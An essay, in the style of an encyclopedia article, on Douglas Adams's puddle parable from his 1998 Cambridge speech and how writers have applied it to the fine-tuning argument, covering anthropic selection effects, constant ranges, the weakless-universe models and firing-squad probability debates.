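# Douglas Adams's puddle and the argument from fine-tuning

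## What Adams said and how the story entered the fine-tuning debate

Douglas Adams's puddle is a short comic story about a puddle that mistakes its good fit in its hole for proof that the hole was made for it. Adams (1952–2001), the English author of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, told it in his 1998 speech *Is there an Artificial God?* to explain where the idea of a god comes from. Writers on religion and cosmology now use it mostly to reply to the claim that someone set the basic numbers of physics so that life could exist.

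In the story, a puddle wakes up one morning and thinks that its world, the hole it lies in, fits it rather neatly. The fit seems so staggeringly good that the puddle concludes the hole "must have been made to have me in it". As the sun rises and the air warms, the puddle shrinks, but it remains sure that all will be well because the world was meant for it, so it is surprised when it disappears.

### The speech

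Adams spoke on 11 September 1998 at Magdalene College, Cambridge, during a conference on artificial life called Digital Biota 2. The conference website, *Digital Biota II* (1998), advertised four days on how to build living things out of software and whether they might one day be intelligent or even conscious. Its list of speakers included Adams, the zoologist Richard Dawkins, the philosopher Margaret Boden and Christopher Langton, who edited the journal *Artificial Life*. One sponsor was the programmer Steve Grand's company, CyberLife, which Times Higher Education reported the next month had just produced *Creatures 2*, a game with simulated biology. Adams was therefore talking to people whose work was getting complicated behaviour out of simple rules. He called himself an out-and-out atheist and assumed that most of the audience agreed with him.

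Adams spoke without a script. The archive of St John's College, Cambridge, holds a 16-page typescript with handwritten annotations, *Is There an Artificial God?* (1998), and catalogues it as the transcript of an extemporised lecture. In *Eulogy for Douglas Adams*, Dawkins (2001) says the text survives thanks to whoever switched on a tape recorder. Grand passed the transcript to the website Biota.org, which had it online by September 2001. William Heinemann published it in *The Salmon of Doubt*, a collection of Adams's writings, on 11 May 2002, the first anniversary of his death.

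### The toolmaker

The puddle illustrates an argument Adams had just made about an early human who makes tools. He began with two ways a creature can come to suit its surroundings. When animals end up somewhere colder, genes for thicker coats spread over several generations. The toolmaker does not have to wait, because he can take a thick coat from another animal. Tools let people change the world to suit themselves, and Adams thought they also taught people to think in terms of purposes, since a person makes a tool to do something with it.

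At the end of a good day's work, the toolmaker looks around. The mountains have caves that shelter him from rain and bears, the forest has nuts and berries, and the stream has water. His cousin has caught a mammoth, which they can use for food, clothing and weapons. The toolmaker asks, "So who made this then?" Adams called the question treacherous. The only makers the toolmaker knows are people like himself, so he imagines a maker who is much bigger and more powerful than he is, invisible, and probably male. Because the toolmaker makes things for a reason, he asks what this maker made the world for. He concludes that the maker made it for him, because it feeds and shelters him.

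Adams then introduced the puddle with the words "This is rather as if", to show how silly the last step is. Further on, he attributed the mistake to "a falseness in our perspective". People forget, he said, that they evolved in a particular landscape, with skills and ways of seeing that helped them survive there. Asking who made a thing, and why, is useful to a toolmaker when he picks up an axe, but it leads him astray when he asks it of a mountain.

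The comparison is inexact because some of the fit the toolmaker admires is his own work. He has altered part of his world, whereas the puddle has not changed its hole. But both came after the surroundings they fit, and both mistakenly think those surroundings were made to fit them.

The whole passage concerns caves, food and water. Later in the speech, Adams mentioned gravity and the nuclear forces as examples of principles that scientists had worked out by looking closely. He also spent a few minutes on the possibility of many universes, drawing on the physicist David Deutsch's book *The Fabric of Reality*, but he was discussing the odd behaviour of light in quantum theory. He never asked whether life could have arisen if gravity had been stronger, and he never mentioned the constants of physics. He did argue more generally against explaining complexity by a designer. He said a designer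 must be more complex than the thing designed, so anyone who accepts one has to ask what stands above the designer, and the result is "gods all the way up". The argument could also apply to a designer of physical constants, but Adams was thinking of living things.

Adams went on to discuss useful fictions rather than ending the speech with an attack on religion. He said that money has value only because people agree to exchange it, yet cooperation would collapse without it. In his account of Bali, a temple calendar governed the rice harvest until outside advisers in the 1970s replaced it with pesticides and a calendar of their own. Yields rose for two or three years, then crashed as the balance between pests and predators broke down, and the farmers went back to the temple calendar. He also saw some value in feng shui, the Chinese practice of arranging buildings, though he admitted that he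 knew very little about it. There are no dragons, he said, but asking how a dragon would move through a house may lead to one that suits people and other animals. He concluded that there is no actual god but there is an "artificial" one, a fiction people have made that helps them live together. He advised his listeners to find out what such fictions do before throwing them away.

### The terms of the debate

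In the fine-tuning argument, a *constant* is a number that physicists have to measure because theory does not derive it. The essay *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* (2025) gives the example of the ratio between the masses of the proton and the electron. Physicists have measured the proton to be 1836.15 times as heavy as the electron, but no known theory requires that value.

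*Fine-tuning* is the claim that life is possible only if certain constants and initial conditions of the universe lie in a narrow range. Philosophers call a universe, or a value of a constant, *life-permitting* if it allows life to arise somewhere. The term "fine-tuning" comes from engineering, where someone does the tuning, but the philosopher Simon Friederich (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* entry, does not make a designer part of the definition. The astronomers Geraint Lewis and Luke Barnes (2021), in *The trouble with “puddle thinking”*, likewise insist that a universe can be fine-tuned for life without having a fine-tuner. Many physicists who are not religious accept fine-tuning.

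A *design argument* is an argument that an intelligent maker best explains some feature of the world. William Paley, an English clergyman, gave the best-known version in 1802. He argued that anyone who finds a watch lying in a field will infer a watchmaker, and that living things call for the same inference. Adams's toolmaker makes a crude design argument. The more recent *fine-tuning argument* is that fine-tuning is too improbable to be chance and so supports another explanation, such as a designer or a *multiverse*, a hypothetical collection of many universes with different constants.

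An *observation selection effect* is a bias in evidence that arises because any situation we observe must contain an observer. Every astronomer who has studied planets has done so from a planet where astronomers can live, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that most planets are habitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in the preprint *Fine Tuning* that an account of fine-tuning counts as "anthropic" when it relies on such an effect.

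### How the story reached the constants

Adams probably told the story on other occasions too. In his eulogy in London on 17 September 2001, Dawkins called it one of Adams's set-pieces and said he had heard it more than once. Dawkins had already described it in a lament written within a day of Adams's death in May. He described Adams miming the puddle as it settled into its depression in the ground, and explained that the joke mocks the "vain conceit" that the universe must be "pre-ordained for us" because we are so well suited to live in it. This is a fair reading, though already broader than the original, in which the toolmaker was admiring a valley rather than the universe. Dawkins did not mention constants either.

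The way people quoted the story probably mattered as much as what they said about it. In the eulogy, Dawkins read out separate paragraphs of the transcript, and his extract starts with "imagine a puddle", which leaves out the toolmaker. Later writers have mostly started the quotation at the same place or within a few words of it. Lewis and Barnes keep "This is rather as if", but without the toolmaker, "This" has nothing to refer to. A reader who sees only the puddle can take the hole to stand for anything, including the laws of physics.

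By 2007 at least one reader had connected the puddle to fine-tuning. The personal blog post *Douglas Adam's Puddle* presents the fine-tuning of the constants as a choice between a hugely improbable coincidence and a god in control, and says that Adams "took on the debate", though nothing in his speech suggests that he did. The story also circulated as a picture with the quotation printed on it. Patheos' *Is the Puddle Half Smart or Half Stupid?* responds to one such picture and takes its point about fine-tuning to be that if the universe could not sustain beings like us, nobody would be here to discuss it. The post reasonably adds that a puddle able to philosophise would be astonishing to come across.

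The most explicit application of the puddle to fine-tuning is in a mathematics magazine article, *Watching the cosmos* (Freiberger, 2016). The article opens with the puddle, then discusses the gravitational constant, the fine-structure constant (which measures the strength of electromagnetism) and the cosmological constant (which measures the effect of dark energy on the expansion of the universe). Freiberger writes that people who infer a god from these values make the puddle's mistake. The article explains that mistake in two ways. The first explanation is that the hole was there before the puddle. The second comes from the philosopher of physics David Wallace, who points out that we can make our observations only in a universe that can support us, so a life-permitting value should not surprise us much. This selection effect would hold even if nothing in the universe had ever adapted to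 anything.

Other retellings have stayed closer to Adams. In the Geological Society's *Puddle thinking*, the editor Ted Nield uses the "Parable of the Puddle" to comment on how readily people assume that things are about them, a point that doesn't depend on physics.

Opponents of the story also disagree about what it claims. Lewis and Barnes are fond of Adams and think the story teaches a sound lesson about keeping the observer in mind. They object to people who use the phrase "puddle thinking" to dismiss fine-tuning. Their main complaint is that a puddle can fit any hole, but life cannot exist in just any universe. *Why the Puddle Analogy Fails against Fine Tuning*, from the Christian apologetics group Stand to Reason, adopts their analysis. The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, answering a reader in Reasonable Faith's *Should a Puddle Be Surprised It Exists?*, treats the story as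 a restatement of the anthropic principle, an attempt to use a selection effect to remove surprise. Lewis and Barnes are attacking a claim about how water takes its shape, and Craig is attacking a claim about what observers can expect to see, so a reply to one claim does not address the other.

Hugh Ross, an astronomer who founded the Christian organisation Reasons to Believe, applied the puddle label even more loosely. Ross (2021), in *Black Holes as Evidence of God’s Care*, argued that human life needs a universe with black holes, that we live in a region safe from them, and that both facts point to a caring creator. He then reported in Reasons to Believe's *Does the Puddle Analogy Explain Cosmic Fine-Tuning?* that one of the paper's anonymous reviewers had used the puddle argument against him. The journal published the reviews, and none of them mentions a puddle or Adams. The second reviewer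 called Ross's inference a fallacy, writing that the past of course led to whatever fact one picks, with or without a plan. In a second round of review, the reviewer added that by the same logic the entire history of the universe would be a plan to produce whatever the reviewer was doing at that moment.

That objection is a good one, but it is not Adams's. It is that Ross picks out one result after the event and treats it as the goal. It does not depend on one thing adjusting to another or on an observer being present, and it would apply to a particular pebble on a beach as well as to humankind. Ross answered that philosophers, including Craig, had already dealt with such criticisms, and he revised his opening paragraph to mention the charge. His history of the story is also unreliable. He traces the argument back "at least 50 years" to Adams, which would mean about 1971, when Adams was nineteen,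 27 years before the Cambridge speech.

### Montaigne's gosling and Pangloss's spectacles

Satire on the belief that the world exists for one's own benefit is much older than Adams. In the sixteenth century, the French essayist Michel de Montaigne imagined a gosling that held this belief in his *Apology for Raymond Sebond* (the HyperEssays translation says "goose", but Montaigne's word, *oison*, means a gosling). The gosling reasons that the earth is there for it to walk on and the sun to give it light, and that man is its servant, since he houses it and sows and grinds grain for it. It is not troubled that man also eats it, because man does the same to his own kind, and geese eat the worms that eat man. Montaigne introduces this speech with a remark by the Greek poet Xenophanes that if animals have gods, they surely picture them as animals. Adams's toolmaker makes both mistakes when he imagines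 a god in his own likeness and then supposes that this god had him in mind.

Voltaire's *Candide* (1759) is closer to the puddle. In the first chapter (Standard Ebooks edition), the tutor Pangloss teaches that everything exists for the best of ends. He says that noses exist to carry spectacles, which is why we have spectacles, and that legs are meant for stockings and pigs for eating. The joke works because noses came first and opticians shaped spectacles to fit them, just as the hole came first and the water ran into it. Adams named neither writer in the speech, and these similarities do not show that he borrowed from them.

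### Three ideas in one story

The puddle fits its hole because water flows. If the hole had been longer or deeper, the water would have taken that shape and fit just as well. Adams's animals with their thickening coats also fit their surroundings by adjusting to them. This kind of explanation requires a process that changes one thing to match another, such as gravity acting on a liquid or natural selection acting on a herd. It applies to the constants of physics only if life could have adjusted to other constants in a similar way.

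Suppose instead that water were rigid and a puddle could exist only in a hole of exactly one shape. Most holes would stay empty. Any puddle that woke up would still find itself in a hole that fitted, because the other holes would have no puddle to wake up. The observer's presence guarantees the fit, without the water adjusting to the hole. Cosmologists call this reasoning the weak anthropic principle, and it holds even if life-permitting universes are extremely rare. Philosophers dispute whether it leaves anything for a designer or a multiverse to explain.

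The puddle's last mistake is to infer from its present fit that it will be safe in future, because whoever wanted it in the hole will keep it there. That inference can fail even when the belief about purpose is partly true. The farmer houses and feeds Montaigne's gosling on purpose, but he means to eat it. The inference can also fail for someone who has no belief about makers and just expects a comfortable place to stay comfortable. This was the part of the story that Adams himself applied to his audience, when he told them it was something to watch out for and went on to talk about the death of the sun.

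## Does life fit the universe as water fits a hole?

If the puddle fits its hole only because water flows, the story gives an argument against design with these steps:

1. If one thing took its shape from another, the fit between them needs no designer.
2. Water takes its shape from its hole.
3. Life takes its shape from its world.
4. So the fit between life and its world needs no designer.

The line about water shows how a close fit can arise without anyone planning it. Someone may still have dug the hole, and the argument shows only that the fit is no reason to think so. The argument also depends on what "world" means, since life may have been shaped by the local climate but not by the strength of gravity.

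### Where the argument works

The argument succeeds against design arguments that start from how well organisms suit their habitats. In the thick-coat example from Douglas Adams's speech, the animals change to suit a climate that stays the same. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, writing in Inference (2020), grants that before Darwin and Wallace, the match between living things and their surroundings reasonably suggested an intelligent creator. Natural selection removed that reason for inferring a creator by explaining how organisms come to match their surroundings.

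But natural selection requires creatures that reproduce, differ from one another and pass on their differences, and those creatures need stable atoms and a source of energy. Krauss mentions a Harvard chemist, Lawrence Henderson, who saw this difficulty in 1913. Henderson accepted that evolution had fitted life to the Earth, but found it more surprising that the Earth's chemistry was so suitable for life. Krauss answers that physicists have since worked out how stars make carbon, nitrogen and oxygen in abundance. But the nuclear reactions in stars depend on the constants, so we can still ask why the constants are so suitable for life.

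### Doug and his hole

Lewis and Barnes approach the constants of nature by asking why a puddle fits its hole. They write that "Any hole will do for a puddle" because water is fluid, the hole is solid and gravity constantly pulls the water down. Their puddle, Doug, is amazed at the match because he does not know these three facts.

Life could not adapt to every possible universe. A universe might recollapse one second after it began, or be so sparse that no two particles in it ever interact. Such a universe would contain no creatures, so there would be nothing to adapt over the generations. In the puddle story, gravity makes fluid water take the shape of a solid hole. Lewis and Barnes then ask what plays the part of the water, the hole and gravity in the match between what our universe does and what life requires. The story does not answer this question, and they argue that until someone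 does, using the puddle against fine-tuning amounts to saying that perhaps a solution exists.

They agree with Doug that the match deserves an explanation, and think he would be unwise to dismiss design without a good reason. His friends Lock and Key also match remarkably well, and in their case somebody did make one to fit the other. Doug's mistake, as Douglas Adams told the story, is that he infers a maker from the fit without looking into how the fit came about.

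The one-second universe shows that life could not arise in every universe, but it does not show that lifeless universes are common. A defender of the puddle analogy could accept that a few universes would be lifeless and still hold that life would adapt to most of the others. Whether it would is a question for physics, and depends on how far the constants could change before nothing complicated could form.

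In Reasonable Faith, Craig raises a different problem. The fluidity of water explains why a particular puddle has its shape, but the fine-tuning argument is about why there is a life-permitting universe at all. The matching question would be why there are puddles. Craig thinks the comparison fails here, because puddles can be any shape or size and so need no fine-tuning.

He is right about the question, but his claim about puddles is too hasty. Water forms a puddle only while it is liquid, which depends on temperature and pressure, and Doug cannot adjust to those as he adjusts to a hole. In the original story, the puddle disappears when the air warms up, although the hole has not changed shape. A puddle that wondered why there was any liquid water would be asking a question much closer to the physicists'.

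### Stenger, Barnes and other forms of life

The physicist Victor Stenger tried to extend the puddle's kind of fit to the constants, and his *Defending The Fallacy of Fine-Tuning* (2012) ends with the slogan "We are fine-tuned to the universe." This means, plainly enough, that living things came later and adapted to what was there, although Craig calls a slogan of this kind unintelligible. Krauss illustrates the idea with a man, alone in the world, who looks down and marvels that his legs are exactly long enough to reach the ground. He suggests that a universe with a very different cosmological constant might contain intelligent gas clouds, or living groups of electrons and positrons, wondering why their universe suited them so well.

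Nobody can rule this out, since we know of only one kind of life. But Krauss doesn't explain how a cloud of electrons and positrons would store information or reproduce. His better evidence is that microbes on Earth survive in extreme heat, high pressure and strong acid, but they all live under the same constants as we do. Lewis and Barnes answer that physicists are studying the conditions for complexity rather than for creatures like us. They have in mind universes with no chemistry, or where not even two particles can stick together. Unfamiliar forms of life support the puddle analogy only if they could exist even in those universes.

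Stenger conceded that life as we know it would not exist if the constants were slightly different. He disputed a claim he found in religious writing, that changing any one of five quantities by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would make every kind of life impossible. He offered explanations for those five from existing physics. For example, inflation, a proposed burst of very rapid expansion, may have driven the expansion rate of the early universe close to the required value. He thought that the remaining 25 or so quantities were tuned to within 10 to 20 percent at best, and that Barnes might want to reduce this to 1 to 5 percent.

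Physics can answer the fine-tuning argument in a different way from the puddle. If inflation set the universe's expansion rate, it explains why the rate has the value it does, whether or not life could have adapted to another.

*The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (Barnes, 2011) criticised Stenger's book *The Fallacy of Fine-Tuning* at length. Barnes uses "fine-tuning" to mean that only a small part of all possible physics permits life. This does not require life to be made of carbon, or our universe to be the best one for life. Several of his warnings concern how to measure "small". A dart that lands 3 millimetres from the centre of a dartboard could have landed twice as far away and still hit the bullseye, but this does not make the bullseye large. We should compare the bullseye with the whole area where the dart could have landed. Similarly, we learn little from stating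 a constant's life-permitting range as a percentage of its present value unless we know what other values were possible.

Barnes also pointed out that a universe has to meet all the requirements for life together. The right laws for complex molecules don't help if the universe recollapses before atoms can form. This matters for MonkeyGod, a simple program Stenger wrote that lets users choose constants and see, among other things, how long stars would last. He found that a wide range of constants gave long-lived stars. According to *Searching for variations in the fine-structure constant and the proton-to-electron mass ratio* (2012), Barnes objected in 2010 that Stenger's model universes also needed stable atoms, complex chemistry and planets large enough for ecosystems. Stenger replied that he had called them "toy universes" and asked whether Barnes really expected him to simulate entire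 ones.

Stenger has a good case against the figure of one part in 10<sup>40</sup>, but Barnes defends a much weaker claim and is right about the measurement. Stenger's own figure of 20 percent is the most relevant to the puddle. If a puddle, unlike ordinary ones, could exist only in holes within 20 percent of a certain size, the fluidity of water would not fully explain its fit.

### A universe without the weak force

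Some physicists have gone further than changing a constant and removed one of the four fundamental forces, the weak force. It allows neutrons to turn into protons and vice versa, and stars like the Sun need it to start fusing hydrogen. Harnik, Kribs and Perez (2006), in *A Universe Without Weak Interactions*, worked out what would happen without it. They kept gravity, electromagnetism and the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei, at their present strengths. They also kept the masses of the electron and the three lightest quarks, two of which are the main constituents of protons and neutrons. But they cut the ratio of ordinary matter to photons by a factor of about a hundred.

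Because matter is so thinly spread, the Big Bang leaves plenty of hydrogen and much more deuterium (hydrogen with an extra neutron) than it did in our universe. Stars can fuse protons with deuterium without the weak force. In the model, they burn for billions of years, make elements up to iron and scatter them by exploding.

Clavelli and White (2006) replied in *Problems in a weakless universe* that life there would have too little oxygen. Most of our oxygen comes from exploding massive stars, and these explosions depend on neutrinos, particles that act through the weak force. The kind of supernova that would still occur supplies less than about 1 percent of our oxygen. They also estimated that the thinner gas in such a universe would take about a hundred times longer to cool and form stars. Without radioactivity, rocky planets would lose their internal heat after about a billion years, and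 would then lose the volcanoes that help keep a climate stable.

Twelve years after the idea first appeared, the astrophysicist Fred Adams and two colleagues took account of the free neutrons left over from the Big Bang, whose abundance the original proposal had not dealt with (Grohs, Howe and Adams 2018, *Universes without the Weak Force*). They found that the neutrons delay the cooling of gas but do not stop stars from forming. Oxygen is scarce at first, though later generations of stars would probably make more of it. They concluded that such universes could still be habitable. Their calculations cover nuclei, gas and stars, so they give little evidence about whether life would arise.

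This is good evidence against the idea that any large change in physics must be fatal, but poor evidence that life fits the universe as water fits a hole, because life does none of the adjusting. Harnik and colleagues chose the other values to keep chemistry and nuclear physics almost the same as ours, since anything stranger would have been too hard to calculate. Barnes compares this sort of freedom to walking a tightrope, where there are many places to stand but all of them are on the rope. Harnik and colleagues also found that no change they made to the other quantities allowed a universe with any large structures to have a cosmological constant anywhere near the enormous value that theory suggests.

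### How wide would the range have to be?

Fred Adams (2019), in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, reviewed how far each constant could vary. He counted a universe as viable if it could make complex nuclei, planets, stars and galaxies, and assumed that observers of some kind would follow, whether "mice or dolphins or androids". By this test, the strength of gravity can vary by a factor of more than 10<sup>10</sup> and the fine-structure constant by a factor of about 10<sup>4</sup>. The mass of the down quark is among the most tightly limited quantities, but it can still vary by a factor of about seven, and he remarks that tuning a radio takes far more precision.

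These ranges are wide partly because Fred Adams dropped requirements earlier writers had imposed. If deuterium had to be stable and pairs of protons had to be unstable, the strong force could vary by only about 15 percent, but his models of stars work without either condition. Stars in our universe make carbon by fusing three helium nuclei, and requiring that reaction would limit the strong force to changes of about 2 percent. But a small change in the constants would make beryllium-8 stable, and stars could then make carbon by another route.

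More recent figures look much tighter. Meißner, Metsch and Meyer (2025), in *Fine-tunings in nucleosynthesis and the emergence of life*, report that stars stop making enough carbon and oxygen if the masses of the light quarks change by somewhere between 0.4 and 5 percent, depending on how one models the forces inside nuclei. The limit for the fine-structure constant is 7.5 percent. These limits concern the usual way of making carbon, so they do not contradict Fred Adams, who also counted other ways. The paper also gives even tighter limits from the Big Bang, one of them below a tenth of a percent, but those mark where the predicted amounts of light elements stop matching the observed amounts, and a universe with a little more deuterium than ours could still have life.

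*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology* (2026) moves the question from the constants to the laws. For hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms, it counts roughly a hundred constraints and only one free parameter. A typical set of laws with so few free parameters could not meet that many constraints, so the structure of our laws must be special. If that is right, there was hardly anything to tune. But the argument concerns our form of life, and someone who expects other forms under other laws need not accept it.

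People who agree on the limits might still disagree about whether the ranges are wide. Fred Adams measured them in factors of ten, and Barnes had already warned that a logarithmic scale can make a small region look big. For example, gravity between two protons is about 10<sup>36</sup> times weaker than electromagnetism, and stars can work only if it is at least about 10<sup>32</sup> times weaker. If every ratio of gravity to electromagnetism between zero and one were equally likely, only about one in 10<sup>32</sup> would allow working stars. If each factor of ten were equally likely instead, the limit would rule out the largest 32 and leave all the smaller ones, so the permitted share could be large. Fred Adams has some reason to prefer factors of ten, since the masses of the six known quarks are spread fairly evenly on that scale, but he says that nobody knows the true probabilities.

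The puddle analogy requires more than a wide range of life-permitting constants. Let *S* be the set of values that the constants could have had, and let *L* be the part of *S* that permits life. Fine-tuning is the claim that *L* is a very small part of *S*. For life to fit the universe as water fits a hole, *L* would have to be all of *S*, or nearly all. If *L* were half of *S*, a life-permitting universe would be unsurprising, but it would still be a matter of luck, like a coin landing heads.

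Fred Adams's ranges may be wide enough to make the constants much less surprising, depending on the scale. But he finds that any viable universe needs weak gravity and a fine-structure constant well below one, so life cannot fit just any values as water fits any hole. Adaptation can explain why living things suit the particular values they have within *L*, but not why those values are in *L*.

### The mud worms

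In 1987 the philosopher John Earman told a story, quoted in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* (Fumagalli 2025), about a species of mud worms that are filled with wonder when they discover that they could not survive if the mud conducted heat slightly differently. Unlike the puddle, the worms have a narrow requirement, so the objection that Lewis and Barnes raise against Doug does not apply to them. Yet we are not inclined to think that someone chose the mud's conductivity for the worms' benefit.

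Earman's story shows that something can depend narrowly on a constant without looking intended. Complicated things generally depend on many facts, any of which could have been different. Fumagalli discusses the story alongside an argument from the philosopher Cory Juhl, who points out that nobody offers a fine-tuning argument for a pebble in one's back yard, even though it also depends on many such facts.

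In slightly different mud these worms would have died, but other worms might have evolved to suit it. If the constants are fine-tuned, however, no life could have evolved under most other values. The worms are a close parallel to us only if Stenger and Krauss are right that different constants would have produced different life.

Fumagalli has two replies. In the first, he imagines a monkey at a keyboard that types the 5,020 letters of the first canto of Dante's *Inferno*. Every other string of 5,020 letters is just as improbable, but for most of them we have no better explanation than chance. We do have a better explanation for the canto, since someone may have arranged the result. An improbable result therefore calls for an explanation when some hypothesis other than chance would make it much more likely. His second reply is that intelligent life has a value that most other things lack,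 because intelligent beings can explore the cosmos, make moral decisions and wonder what their lives mean. That would explain why people ask about life and not about pebbles. It also avoids favouring humans, since any creature with those abilities would count.

The appeal to value is weaker than it looks, because it makes a difference only if something, such as a designer who cared about value, was likely to bring about valuable results. Fumagalli does not try to settle which explanations he favours. He says that if the appeal supports any of the alternatives to chance, it supports them as a group. That is true, but how much it supports the group depends on how plausible such a designer was to begin with.

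The appeal to value also works better against the pebble than against the worms. Earman's worms measure the properties of mud, work out what would have killed them and marvel at the result. They probably have the kind of value that Fumagalli says calls for an explanation, so by his standard their wonder would be as reasonable as ours.

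## Should observers be surprised that their universe allows observers?

A puddle that wakes up must find itself in a hole, because without a hole there would be no puddle. As the example of rigid water showed, this guarantees that the puddle fits its hole even if neither adjusts to the other.

The physicist Arthur Eddington illustrated this kind of filtering with a fishing net. Suppose fish shorter than ten centimetres slip through the mesh. The net doesn't change the length of any fish, but it brings up only the longer ones, whether or not the lake also holds shorter ones. We therefore cannot infer from the catch whether the lake has any shorter fish.

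### Dicke and the age of the universe

In the 1930s the physicist Paul Dirac noticed that two enormous numbers were nearly the same. According to Lewis and Barnes, he found that the electrical force between an electron and a proton is about 10<sup>40</sup> times as strong as the gravitational force between them, and that the age of the universe is about 10<sup>39</sup> times the time an electron takes to orbit in an atom. Dirac suspected that an undiscovered law explained the match.

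Robert Dicke gave a simpler explanation in 1961. The age of the universe depends on when somebody measures it, and nobody could have measured it very early. The young universe held almost nothing but hydrogen and helium, and stars had to make and scatter carbon and calcium before there could be living things. In the distant future, most stars will have burnt out and life will be rare. Observers should therefore expect to find a universe somewhat older than the lifetime of a star. A simple model of stars gives that lifetime in terms of physical constants, and Dirac's coincidence follows from it.

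The astrophysicist Brandon Carter named this kind of reasoning in 1973. His *weak anthropic principle* was that our position in space and time is "inevitably privileged to some extent", because observers can live only in some places and at some times. His *strong* principle extended this to the physical constants, which must allow observers at some stage. Carter used "must" to express an inference, as in "there is frost on the ground, so it must be cold". In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler redefined both terms. Their weak principle covers the constants as well, and their strong principle includes speculations that observers bring the universe into being. The puddle argument, when applied to the constants, is therefore an example of what Barrow and Tipler call the weak principle and Carter called the strong one.

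Dicke's explanation has the advantage that the universe passed through long ages without observers, so there were other times for the selection effect to exclude. Nobody knows, however, whether there are other universes with other constants. If ours is the only one, we can still ask why it permits life, just as we could ask why the only patch of ground in the world had a hole in it.

### The firing squad

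The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the selection effect defeats the fine-tuning argument even if there is only one universe. He compared hypotheses by their likelihoods. Let *E* be the fact that the constants are life-permitting. *E* is very probable if a designer wanted life and very improbable if the constants were a matter of chance, so it seems to favour design. But we could not have observed anything else. Let *O* be the fact that we exist to observe. Once we take *O* into account,

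*P*(*E* | chance, *O*) = *P*(*E* | design, *O*) = 1.

The two likelihoods are equal, so *E* favours neither hypothesis, just as the catch of long fish favours neither view of the lake.

The philosopher John Leslie had already answered arguments of this kind with a story about a firing squad. Richard Swinburne, a leading defender of the fine-tuning argument for God, also uses the story. Suppose twelve marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. Each misses by accident once in a hundred shots, so the probability that all twelve miss by accident is 10<sup>−24</sup>. Before the shots, the prisoner puts the probability of a secret plan to miss at one in a billion, or 10<sup>−9</sup>. If there was a plan, all twelve were certain to miss.

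The misses are then 10<sup>24</sup> times as probable with a plan as without one. Multiplying by the prior odds of 10<sup>−9</sup> gives odds of 10<sup>15</sup> to 1 in favour of a plan. If the prisoner instead follows Sober and takes survival as given, the likelihoods are equal, because a living prisoner was bound to find that the marksmen had missed, whether they planned to or not. The odds then stay at a billion to one against a plan, and the prisoner should conclude that all twelve marksmen missed by accident.

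Hardly anyone accepts this second answer. A spectator of the same shots would be almost certain of a plan, and it would be strange if the prisoner could not agree after talking it over with the spectator. In *The Argument from Cosmological Fine-Tuning*, the philosopher Roger White, whose version of the example has fifty rifles, identifies the confusion. It was inevitable that we would find the constants life-permitting *if* we observed them, but not that we would observe anything.

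The second answer also contains an arithmetic mistake. The final odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods, and we must calculate both from the same background information. The prisoner's figure of one in a billion dates from before the shots. If we take survival as given in the likelihoods, we must also take it as given in the prior odds, and the odds of a plan given survival are already 10<sup>15</sup> to 1. Sober is right that *E* adds nothing to *O*, but *O* may itself be strong evidence. In *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005), Jonathan Weisberg likewise traced Sober's mistake to confusion about what belongs in the background, and argued that Sober's view would rule out inferences that are plainly correct.

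Sober at first accepted that a selection effect undermines the prisoner's inference too. He later defended his argument by distinguishing the prisoner's case from ours. The prisoner was alive before the shots and could ask how likely he was to survive them, whereas nobody was alive before the constants had their values. If the constants kept switching between life-permitting and deadly values, our continued survival might be evidence for design, but the fine-tuning argument assumes that the constants stay fixed.

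This difference is real, but it probably doesn't matter so much. Suppose a woman learns that a machine picked one number out of a trillion before she was conceived, and that her parents would have remained childless if it had picked any other. Her parents could reasonably suspect that someone had rigged the machine. It would be odd if she could not reasonably suspect it too, merely because she did not exist at the time.

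The main difficulty for the fine-tuning argument is assigning a prior probability to design. The prisoner knows something about marksmen and plots, but to estimate the probability of design, we have to imagine how plausible it would seem to someone who didn't know that life existed. The philosopher Bradley Monton has pointed out how hard that is. The prior probability can determine whether we should infer design. Peter van Inwagen imagines being forced to draw from 1,048,576 straws, with instant death for drawing any but the shortest, and says that a survivor should conclude that someone rigged the draw. Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson correctly replied that this depends on how plausible rigging was beforehand. If its prior probability was one in a billion, as with the firing squad, the odds after drawing the shortest straw would still be about 950 to 1 against rigging.

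### Is the narrow range itself evidence?

Fumagalli answers Sober by appealing to different evidence, namely that the life-permitting range is narrow. Our existence guarantees that the constants lie in that range, but not that the range is narrow. Physicists had to discover its narrowness, and they had expected a wider range. Fumagalli adds that Sober accepted in 2019 that selection effects do not undermine this finding. A puddle might know that it was in a hole and still be surprised to learn that a hole of almost any other shape would have stayed dry.

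Weisberg, who had defended the fine-tuning argument against Sober, raised a problem for this version in 2010. We already knew that life exists, and he saw no reason to think that a narrow range of constants that allow life would be more probable if there were a designer than if there were not. A designer who wanted life could have chosen laws that allow it under almost any constants. Weisberg left open whether the existence of life supports design, but argued that the narrow range adds no further support.

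The philosopher Darren Bradley replied in *Weisberg on design* (2012) that how strongly life supports design depends on *x*, the fraction of possible settings of the constants that allow life. If the constants were set by chance, the probability of life is *x*. If a designer made sure of life, the probability is 1, so life is 1/*x* times as probable on design as on chance. If any setting would do, as any hole will do for an ordinary puddle, then *x* is 1 and life is no evidence of design. If only one setting in a million would do, life is a million times as probable on design as on chance. The prisoner is in a similar position if he learns, after surviving, that the marksmen were experts rather than raw recruits. He already knew that he had survived, but now he has much more reason to suspect a plan.

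Bradley's reply works if a designer was no less likely than chance to produce laws with a narrow range. White (2011), in *What fine-tuning's got to do with it*, argues that Weisberg's own assumptions are enough to make the range relevant. Dorst and Dorst, in *Splitting the (In)Difference*, trace the disagreement to what each philosopher expects of a designer. Weisberg treats every possible world with life as equally likely to be the designer's choice. Most such worlds have easy-going laws, so on his view a designer would probably have chosen those. White treats demanding and easy-going laws as equally likely choices, because a designer can set the constants to produce life in either case. Dorst and Dorst compare this designer to a novelist who has decided that the hero will overcome a challenge. That decision gives us no reason to expect an easy challenge, since the novelist can make the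 hero succeed at a hard one.

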